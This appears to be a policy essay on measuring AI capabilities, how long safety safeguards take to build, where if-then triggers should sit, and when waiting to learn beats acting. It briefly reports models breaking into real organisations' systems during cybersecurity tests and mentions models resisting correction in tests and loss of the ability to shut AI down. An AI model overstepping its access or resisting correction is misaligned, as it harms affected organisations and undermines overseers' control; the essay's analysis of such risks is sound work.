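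The difficulty was already visible in the spring. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved so much of the test that little remained to distinguish it from a stronger one. METR also had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. METR (2026) says in its *February 2026 progress report* that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less.

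If the spring estimate of 12 hours had been right in early March, doubling every 3.6 months would have brought the figure to about 60 hours by late November. Starting from 5.3 hours gives 27 hours, which is what METR found. The two sets of tasks differ, so this does not prove that the spring estimate was too high, but it does show that a central estimate is unreliable when a model can already do nearly all the tasks in a test. Even a modest change of tasks can shift the results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the test in January, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent.

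Time horizons are good evidence of how quickly AI systems are becoming able to do longer work without help. This is relevant to any harm that takes many steps, such as breaking into a computer network. But time horizons do not show which harms are possible. A 27-hour horizon on software tasks is little evidence of whether a model can help someone grow a virus. When METR assessed an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered the model's horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes alongside staff impressions, other test scores and whether the model's design or training had changed in ways that matter for risk. It concluded that the model was a low-risk step up from its predecessor.

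Time horizons may overstate ability in real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Inside OpenAI, agents completed 35 percent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, well below what a 27-hour horizon would suggest. Their success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some kinds of code. An average over many tasks could hide a dangerous skill in the same way.

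The 50 percent standard can also understate what a system can do for an attacker. An employer would not give important work to a system that fails half the time, but an attacker who can easily try again may accept a 5 percent success rate. The horizon at that rate is much longer than the published one.

METR has also begun to include tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So for now, AI is reaching the limits of tests faster than before but cannot design their replacements.

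### How fast a test is used up

FrontierMath is a test made up of very hard mathematics problems, run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later recorded 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* recorded 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish strong models.

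OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro showed no sign of one, solving 55 percent of the problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI and 25 percent of those OpenAI could access. Other companies' scores have also risen quickly. Vellum, an AI software company, lists a score of 87.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5.

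Solving hard mathematics problems does not by itself make a model dangerous, but models are also reaching the top scores on tests more closely tied to real dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. While models still failed such tests, a company could cite the failures as evidence that a threshold was some way off. A perfect score removes that evidence, because it shows that the model is at least as capable as the hardest task requires but not how much more capable it is.

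Replacing a test takes money and, more importantly, time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists each complete 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, an equally demanding test a year later would need tasks ten times as long, each taking one person eight working weeks. A late starter could hire more people to work on different tasks at once, but each task would still take eight weeks.

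Tests of dangerous skills also need an isolated environment, which takes time to build and check before testing can start. In 2026, models from several AI companies broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, in some cases because a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. A team that rushes the setup to catch up can cause the kind of harm it is testing for.

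## How long safeguards take to build, and where triggers must sit

A test result is useful only if enough time remains to act on it, so planners need to know how long each kind of safeguard takes to build. Companies and governments rarely say when they began work on a safeguard, but the gaps between their published promises, launches and legal deadlines give rough lead times.

### Safeguards inside a company

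In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous models. The policy described a level of protection called ASL-3 for the next class of risk. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger that level in May 2025, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had 20 months between describing the protections and needing them. The work may have taken less time, because the company may not have started immediately.

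A single safeguard can be quicker to build. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set out in February 2026 to build an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. The company set a deadline of January 2027 and finished in October 2026, after seven and a half months. The full lead time was longer, because Anthropic already had a technical plan in February. From April to September, it compared the method's results with the outsiders' results, and extra engineers would have done little to shorten that comparison.

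Security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, matters because nobody can recall a stolen copy and the thief can strip out its safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concluded that protection against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years. Upgrading existing defences takes less time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a post in which Amodei says Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is a low figure for lead time because Anthropic was adding to defences it had built over years.

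### Outside testers

The British government announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. In November 2024, 19 months after the announcement, it published its first detailed report on a model it had tested before release. That is fast for a new public body, and the institute had money and political backing from the start.

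Even testers with money and skill need companies to give them access. Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced about a month later that a METR team had begun. An evaluator without METR's experience would have needed longer. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year, and it had also examined the best internal models of four companies in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

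Negotiation accounted for some of the wait. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. METR still has no access to customer data or the design of the models. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need the company's approval to publish.

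OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised similar access on 12 September, and the company signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's full findings are therefore unlikely before March 2027, half a year after the promise.

How long OpenAI's safety programme with four outside firms took to build depends on what counts as finished. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among what the evaluators may see. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read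 the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen them. Zvi welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised, and by that measure OpenAI has not yet built the safeguard it announced.

### A law that took more than six years

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Legislators agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate. In July 2026, six days before the first deadline, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The lead time from proposal to application is now more than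 six and a half years, and more than seven for AI built into regulated products.

Supporters of postponement argued that companies could not comply with rules whose technical details were missing. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline. Many member states were also slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Enforcing the rules on time could have forced companies to pay for compliance work and then redo it.

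Digital-rights groups opposed the change, which they saw as part of a wider rollback of protections. Postponement leaves people exposed for longer to systems already in use, and it favours companies that had not prepared over those that had. After one deadline moves at the last moment, companies also have less reason to prepare for the next. The case for waiting would have been stronger if legislators had tied the new dates to a credible plan for finishing the standards. Without such a plan, missing standards could justify another postponement.

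The high-risk duties mostly concern how people use AI, so they are weak evidence about safeguards for a capability threshold. The Act's rules for general-purpose models are more relevant. Legislators added them while negotiating the 2021 proposal, which had not included them, and they have applied since August 2025. Because a bill was already in progress, Europe had rules for such models less than three years after the release of ChatGPT.

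### What money can speed up

Money helps most when work can be done in parallel. A company can hire several teams to test different dangers, or buy more hardware for monitoring. Money helps much less when each step depends on the one before, as when standards bodies wait for a legal text and companies then wait for the standards.

Shortening a project's schedule adds work even when the team meets the new deadline. COCOMO II, a cost model that Barry Boehm and colleagues fitted to 161 software projects, adds 14 percent to the total work if a team has to finish in 85 percent of the normal time, and 43 percent if it has to finish in 75 percent. On those figures, a team could finish a one-year safeguard in nine months with 43 percent more work. The model has no rating for shorter schedules. Fred Brooks, who managed large software projects at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that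 adding people to a late project makes it later, because experienced staff have to stop and train them. A company that plans to add staff to finish sooner should therefore add them at the start.

Spending money to speed up the wrong step achieves almost nothing, as software repair showed in 2026. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers a model that is good at finding security flaws, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that, by 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers.

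The figure of 217 is too low. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 repaired flaws on its dashboard, and Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that this total includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to the report. But 629 is only about one in eight of the flaws reported. There is also an earlier queue of possible flaws waiting to be checked. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 that Anthropic's models had found.

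Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study by the security firm Tuskira that covered about nine weeks in the spring. The programme found about 25 verified flaws a day, and maintainers visibly repaired about 1.5. Doubling the repair rate would have doubled the protection, whereas a model that found flaws twice as fast would have added another 25 a day to the backlog. At 1.5 repairs a day, clearing the backlog from those nine weeks would take nearly three years.

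Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within five hours, so the delay came after they had read it. Their customers then have to test and install each fix. Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months to get from a private report to an installed fix, so a shorter head start for defenders protects few users.

Reducing the backlog at one step can increase it at the next. Anthropic calls human checking the slowest step on its side, and it now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 11,813 new findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

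VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which gives it a reason to criticise a rival source. It found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic, so most of the backlog may never hurt anyone. The backlog is better evidence about lead times than about harm, because it shows that planners have to measure the slowest step before deciding where to spend.

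### Where a trigger has to sit

In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have specific safeguards in place if its models reach a specific capability, and to hold the models back if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky described the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who disagree about timelines can agree to the same commitment, because someone who expects the capability to arrive in 2050 expects it to impose no burden for decades.

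The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the work. If ability doubles every D months and the safeguards take L months to build, AI will improve by a factor of 2^(L/D) in the meantime. So:

Trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−L/D)

At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, ability grows about tenfold in a year. A safeguard that takes a year to build therefore needs a trigger at about a tenth of the dangerous level, and one that takes two years needs a trigger at about a hundredth. The table gives the trigger as a share of the dangerous level for three rates of progress.

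| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 82% | 68% | 46% |
| 6 months | 55% | 31% | 10% |
| 1 year | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 years | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |

If a law took as long as the EU's first high-risk duties, the trigger to start drafting it would have to be set at about one four-millionth of the dangerous level. No test could detect that point, so a legislature cannot wait for a trigger before it starts drafting. It can pass the law early and write the trigger into it, as the EU did with its threshold for training compute.

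Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for rethinking plans that assume long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research. A two-week project is about 80 hours of work. Public models, with time horizons of up to 27 hours, would reach 80 hours in about six months at the current pace. If a government then began building a safeguard that takes a year, models would be handling tasks of about 800 hours, or five months of one person's work, by the time it was ready. The first trigger is therefore early enough only if the danger begins beyond that point. Sarma and colleagues warn that on the shortest timelines there may be too little time to wait for a trigger before acting.

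The calculation works best for dangers that grow with the length of task a model can handle, such as a long attack on a computer network. It is much less useful for an ability that appears suddenly, as pathogen design might, because there is no "tenth of the dangerous level" to look for. The trigger then has to be some easier skill that models acquire first.

Lead time must also include the time spent measuring and deciding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by 15 July. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, almost four months later. If the lag was that long, a safeguard that takes a year to build needs a trigger at about a twentieth of the dangerous level instead of a tenth. METR agrees with Anthropic that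 the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, so the delay probably did little harm this time.

### Noise and faster progress

Measurement error can be as large as the lead time for building a safeguard. The interval around METR's spring estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace. A company relying on that estimate alone could have started a one-year safeguard many months too early or too late.

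The right margin depends on how much worse it is to be late than early. Suppose each month of being late is nine times as bad as each month of being early. The expected loss is then lowest when the chance of being late is 1 in 10, or 1/(1 + 9). If errors follow a bell curve as wide as METR's interval, the company should start about four months sooner than the central estimate implies, which moves the trigger from 10 percent of the dangerous level to about 4 percent. If being late is 99 times as bad, the margin is about eight months and the trigger moves to about 2 percent. Better tests or several independent readings would reduce the error, so the company could use a smaller margin and wait longer before spending money on safeguards.

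A margin for noise gives little protection if progress speeds up. When time horizons were doubling every seven months, a safeguard that takes a year to build needed a trigger at 30 percent of the dangerous level. At today's pace, time horizons grow from that trigger to the dangerous level in about six months, so the safeguard would arrive about six months late. Few people predicted this acceleration. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

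Anthropic's policy partly deals with this by letting the company act on a forecast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold for automated research counts as met if Anthropic observes a doubling in the pace of progress or expects one. The company based its November decision on an expected doubling. On 2 November it had told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and it admitted that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards.

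For a safeguard that takes a long time to build, a forecast is a better trigger than a benchmark score, which shows only what past research has achieved. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and it stopped METR from publishing material that included forecasts for future models. A company can use private forecasts to decide that a threshold has not been met, as well as that it has. Giving evaluators the forecasts and letting them publish their own verdict would reduce that problem without revealing the company's methods.

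### Triggers that move when reached

Under an if-then commitment, a company can put off a safeguard until it has the most reason to avoid it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next level of protection, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not done so in the way it first promised. *Obsolete* reports that a company spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy defines the abilities that would require ASL-4. *Obsolete* responds that the original promise also covered the tests that would give warning of those abilities.

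Anthropic revised the policy again eight days before it released Opus 4, so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to on its own.

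Some revision is reasonable, because the people who wrote the 2023 policy knew little about the models of 2025, and mistakes in a rule can't be fixed if nobody can change it. Timing helps to show whether a company is correcting a mistake or avoiding a commitment. Relaxing a requirement a year before it applies, rather than in the final week, gives others time to object or prepare. Companies could make their promises more credible by agreeing to delay any relaxation by at least the safeguard's lead time.

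Triggers have also led Anthropic to complete safety work. ASL-3 protections were in place when it released Opus 4. The company finished its jailbreak-finding method five weeks before it declared the research threshold met, but nearly three months after the date when METR thinks the models may have crossed it. If there is a 30 percent chance that a company will abandon a promised safeguard, the promise is worth at most 70 percent as much as a safeguard that is certain to arrive on time.

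A company that reaches a trigger unprepared can still hold its models back, which if-then commitments require. But a short pause makes up for little of the time needed to build a safeguard. If a safeguard takes a year to build, a company willing to stop for six weeks can raise the trigger from 10 percent of the dangerous level to 13 percent. If the company waited until its models reached the dangerous level to start building, it would have to stop for the whole year, and its competitors' models would keep improving unless those companies stopped too.

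## When waiting to learn is worth more than acting

A company that starts a safeguard today has to base it on what it now knows about the danger. If the company waits, it may learn that the danger is not real, or that a different safeguard would work better. Whether learning this is worth going unprotected in the meantime depends largely on which mistakes people could later undo.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

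Irreversible harm is a reason to act early, because anyone who waits to learn from it learns too late to prevent it. Unrecoverable spending and rules that are hard to repeal are reasons to wait, because an actor who was wrong about the danger is stuck with them. Both reasons can apply to the same decision. For example, a law that requires companies to get a licence before publishing a model may prevent an irreversible release, but it also creates a licensing office that legislators may find hard to close.

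| Step | How far people can undo it |
|---|---|
| Selling access to a model on the company's own computers | Almost fully, by withdrawing access |
| Publishing a model's weights, or losing them to a thief | Not at all, because copies stay in circulation |
| Building AI into schools, hospitals or offices | Partly, at a cost that rises with time |
| Losing the ability to correct or shut down AI systems | Not at all, if the loss is complete |
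| Hiring safety staff or buying computing power | Mostly, because both have other uses |
| Building systems to comply with one specific rule | Hardly at all |
| Giving a government new powers | Sometimes, after a long fight |

Publishing weights is irreversible, but the harm depends on how soon people would have had the same ability anyway. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, a leak brings the danger forward by a few months, which is still serious if defenders needed that time. A gap that short would also mean that no company can delay a danger for long by guarding its own model.

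It is harder to judge in advance whether use will become entrenched. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) suggest in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that once secondary schools rely on chatbots, removing them may be impossible even if they turn out to harm learning. Gans (2024) gives an example from nuclear power in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*. Heavy-water reactors were at first cheaper to run than light-water ones and probably safer. But nuclear submarines used light-water reactors, private companies built on that work, and other designs fell behind. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in the 1970s, switching would have been very expensive.

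Losing control of AI is the extreme case. People might recover from a partial loss, for instance by cutting a misbehaving agent off from its network. They could not recover from a complete loss, so proof that the danger was real would come too late to use.

### Where option value comes from

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the basic argument in 1974, using wilderness development as their example. A planner can develop a valley now, which can't be undone, or leave it wild and decide later, knowing more about what the wild valley is worth. They showed that a positive expected benefit isn't enough to justify developing now, even if the planner isn't averse to risk, because developing gives up the chance to use what is learned later. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year, showing that planners who treat the average of uncertain outcomes as certain choose the irreversible option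 too often.

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck apply this reasoning to spending. One of their examples is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one item a year forever, starting now. The item sells for $200 today. Next year the price will rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of $773, so the company should wait even though building now would be profitable on average.

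The general rule is to invest only when a project is worth at least β/(β − 1) times its cost, where β is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. If the discount rate is 4 percent, the project pays out 4 percent of its value a year, and that value varies by about 20 percent a year, then β is 2. The company should then wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

So option value favours caution both in releasing a dangerous model and in spending on a safeguard that has no other use. But while the factory's owner risks only a year of sales by waiting, an actor who postpones protection also risks the harm that protection is meant to prevent.

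The prospect of better evidence also gives reasons both for and against acting early. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied people who consume a product that may prove toxic, where the harm depends on the total they consume over two periods and scientists report on the risk in between. Because people can cut back after a bad report, they have less need to be careful beforehand. But they also have a reason to consume less at first, since the total will then be lower if the report is bad.

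"Scientific Progress and Irreversibility" (2000) found that expected learning justifies more caution now only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence measures how much people set aside because the future is uncertain. In the utility function economists use most, the condition holds when relative risk aversion is below 1, and many estimates are above 1. Irreversible harm strengthens the case for caution, but expecting to know more soon is not in itself a reason to act early or to wait.

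### A two-period example

Suppose a danger is real with probability 0.2. Protection costs 10 and works at once. If the danger is real and AI crosses the threshold while nobody is protected, the loss is 200. Everyone learns next period whether the danger is real, and p is the probability that AI crosses the threshold before then.

Acting now costs 10. An actor who waits pays for protection only if the danger proves real, but may suffer the loss first. The expected cost of waiting is:

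0.2 × [200p + 10(1 − p)] = 2 + 38p

Waiting is cheaper if p is below 8/38, or about 21 percent. If the loss is 2,000, p must be below about 2 percent. In general, if the danger is real with probability π, protection costs C and the loss is X, waiting is cheaper when p is below C(1 − π) ÷ [π(X − C)].

A planner who ignored the chance to learn would compare the cost of 10 with an expected loss of up to 40, and might buy protection immediately. If p is close to zero, buying immediately wastes 8 on average, because there is an 80 percent chance that the protection is unnecessary.

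When protection takes time to build, nearly the same limits apply to the chance that the threshold arrives after the project would have finished if started now, but before it would finish if delayed. If the threshold is five years away on average, the project takes two years and the delay lasts one year, that chance is 12 percent. At that chance, waiting would be right if the loss were 200 and badly wrong if it were 2,000.

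### Models of learning about AI

Economists have built several models of how to learn about AI's dangers. Most are about how fast to adopt AI rather than when to invest in safety, but they show where the evidence for safety decisions comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average. At that point, half the sectors using it cannot switch back, and each of those suffers damage of one to five times its output. Each year without trouble makes it less likely that the technology is harmful, so a planner gradually lets more sectors adopt it, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

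The table shows the best adoption path, calculated from their equations, for a new technology whose growth rate is 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points higher than the old one's.

| Years without trouble | Remaining chance that the technology is harmful | Sectors using it, slower growth | Sectors using it, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
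| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology enters the economy sooner but takes longer to spread through it. Its damage grows with its abilities, so a mistake does more harm. Because most of its benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay gives up only a small part of them. The published version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper (2024) limits this result to cases where the damage would be large.

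The slow start in this model is no longer possible for AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI, which leaves more than a billion who do. Learning by waiting is also slow. With these inputs, the chance of harm falls from 20 to 10 percent only after 16 years without trouble. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, and much of the case for going slowly depends on this assumption.

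In the two-period model of Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, wider use of AI in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4, and that the planner gives the second period 90 percent of the weight of the first. Without learning, the planner should use AI if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If use reveals the harm and people can then stop, the model's payoffs justify full use up to a 39 percent chance, because people risk only one period of harm to find out whether AI is safe.

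How much a planner should learn by trying AI depends on whether its use can be reversed. If people cannot stop using it, the same payoffs justify full use at once only when the chance of harm is below 15 percent. Between 15 and about 29 percent, the planner should start with part of the economy (about two thirds of it at 20 percent). Above about 29 percent, nobody should use AI.

The size of the harm also matters. If the damage were 200 times the benefit instead of four times, trying AI to learn about it would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about 1 percent, even if people could stop afterwards. Gans has in mind harms such as job losses and misinformation, which are far better suited to learning by trying than a catastrophe is.

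The alternative is what Gans calls lab learning, in which researchers find the harm before the public does, as in safety evaluations. Gans considers improving these evaluations a promising policy, but warns that laboratory tests can miss harms that depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once millions use it. Testing therefore deserves early funding for dangers such as pathogen design, where releasing a system to find out whether it causes harm is unacceptable. For slower social harms, researchers may learn more by monitoring real use.

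Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. In their model, the company knows more than the regulator and gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society as a whole. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may have scaled up its technology by each date. The regulator revises the cap as evidence comes in and does not penalize the company for anything it does below the cap. For example, a regulator might allow a medical AI system in 100 hospitals this year and decide next year whether to allow it in 1,000.

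They prove that this cap gives society the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however large its stake in success. The company is more eager than society to expand, so if it stays below the cap, it has probably seen, or expects to see, a reason for caution. The regulator therefore loses nothing by letting it go slowly. Of the policies with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator would still want to follow after seeing what the company did. This matters because companies can often guess which threats a government will drop.

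Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a version in which a dangerous technology can become safe as researchers and institutions catch up, though catching up is harder once the technology is in wide use. A slower rollout then gives them time to reduce the danger as well as learn about it. That time is less useful if nobody funds the work, so delaying safety investment reduces the benefit of a speed limit. The model assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap.

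Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a simpler sequence in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a restricted trial. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Taxing the expected harm works less well in their model, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what they believe.

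### Starting small

All these models compare more use with less, but Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, adds a cheaper way to begin. In his model, a business can install an AI system now, wait for better AI, or run a pilot that earns nothing but teaches its staff how to use such systems. More uncertainty about future AI raises the value of both waiting and running a pilot. A pilot beats waiting exactly when the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Tewari is a venture investor writing about business software, but the reasoning carries over to safeguards.

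In the two-period example, suppose the actor can spend 2 now on groundwork, such as hiring a small team and drawing up plans, and finish the job for another 8 if the danger proves real. Suppose also that the groundwork halves the chance of being caught unprotected by speeding up completion. The expected cost is then 3.6 + 19.2p.

| Chance of crossing the threshold first (p) | Act now | Wait | Groundwork now, finish if needed |
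|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| 30% | 10 | 13.4 | 9.4 |
| 40% | 10 | 17.2 | 11.3 |

Groundwork is the best choice when p is about 9 to 33 percent. If the loss is 2,000, the range is about 1 to 3 percent, and above it the actor should buy full protection immediately. Groundwork has no value here unless it shortens the remaining work, so a company that calls a small safety team a pilot should be able to say how much sooner the team would let it finish that work.

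Tewari also finds that committing early is more attractive when a system can use later progress without being rebuilt. A company worried that its monitoring software will be obsolete within a year can therefore design it to work with any model instead of postponing it.

### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that people who act early may build the wrong thing. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that rules tend to lock in the categories in use when they are written. A law might classify all insurance work as high-risk, though it ranges from deciding claims to reading scanned forms. A law that treats a decision as either fully automated or not discourages companies from inventing better forms of human oversight in between.

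In the two-period example, suppose protection bought today has a 50 percent chance of being the wrong kind, and that next period everyone will know which kind is needed. An actor who buys today may then have to pay again next period, or suffer the loss despite having paid. Waiting is now the better choice for p up to 47 percent, instead of 21 percent.

Early action can also aim at the wrong risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think the probability estimates used in AI policy have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Estimates by different forecasters often vary by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that safety research concentrates on what models can do, while little is known about how attackers use AI.

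The largest cost of protection may be the benefits that people give up. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and colleagues give resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, as a present-day example. If lost benefits bring the true cost of protection in the numerical example to 30, waiting is the better choice until p reaches about 71 percent. If the cost is more than 40, nobody should buy protection before the evidence arrives.

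Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions to grow. If publicly available models are only months behind, a government that wants to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation will have to control published models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They give the example of dynamite, which terrorists used widely and which helped justify a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance.

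These arguments are strong against restrictions but much weaker against most safety investment. A testing team does not stop anyone from selling a product, and its staff can work on other dangers if the first one proves imaginary. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and more research on risks. They call these "no regret" policies because they help however AI develops. In the example, if an actor can recover 6 of the 10 when the danger proves unreal, waiting is the better choice only when p is below about 8 percent.

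### How fast the evidence would arrive

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

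How bad the dilemma is depends on how quickly conclusive evidence arrives relative to the threshold. If each could arrive at any time, at its own constant rate, then with the original figures and a loss of 200, waiting is worthwhile only if the evidence's rate is at least 3.75 times the threshold's. With a loss of 2,000, it has to be about 49 times the threshold's. If the threshold is five years away on average, the average wait for evidence can be at most 16 months with the smaller loss and about five weeks with the larger one.

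Little evidence about AI arrives within five weeks. METR's study of the speed-up at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and whether the speed-up is dangerous is a harder question than the one it addressed. Evidence about misuse could come faster than it does. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it contains the incidents that journalists happened to find and chose to cover. The Singapore Consensus calls for reporting systems through which leading developers would supply such evidence. Researchers can collect warning signs of a complete loss of control, such as models that resist correction in tests, but conclusive proof might come only once control is lost.

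Supporters of early rules face a similar problem, because evidence that a rule was mistaken also comes slowly. If a government imposes a restriction and no disaster follows, nobody can easily tell whether the restriction worked or the danger was never there. Products that companies never launched leave no record. Direct evidence of how well the EU's postponed high-risk duties protect people, for example, will not be available for at least another year. An expiry date helps because legislators must re-examine the evidence to keep the rule.

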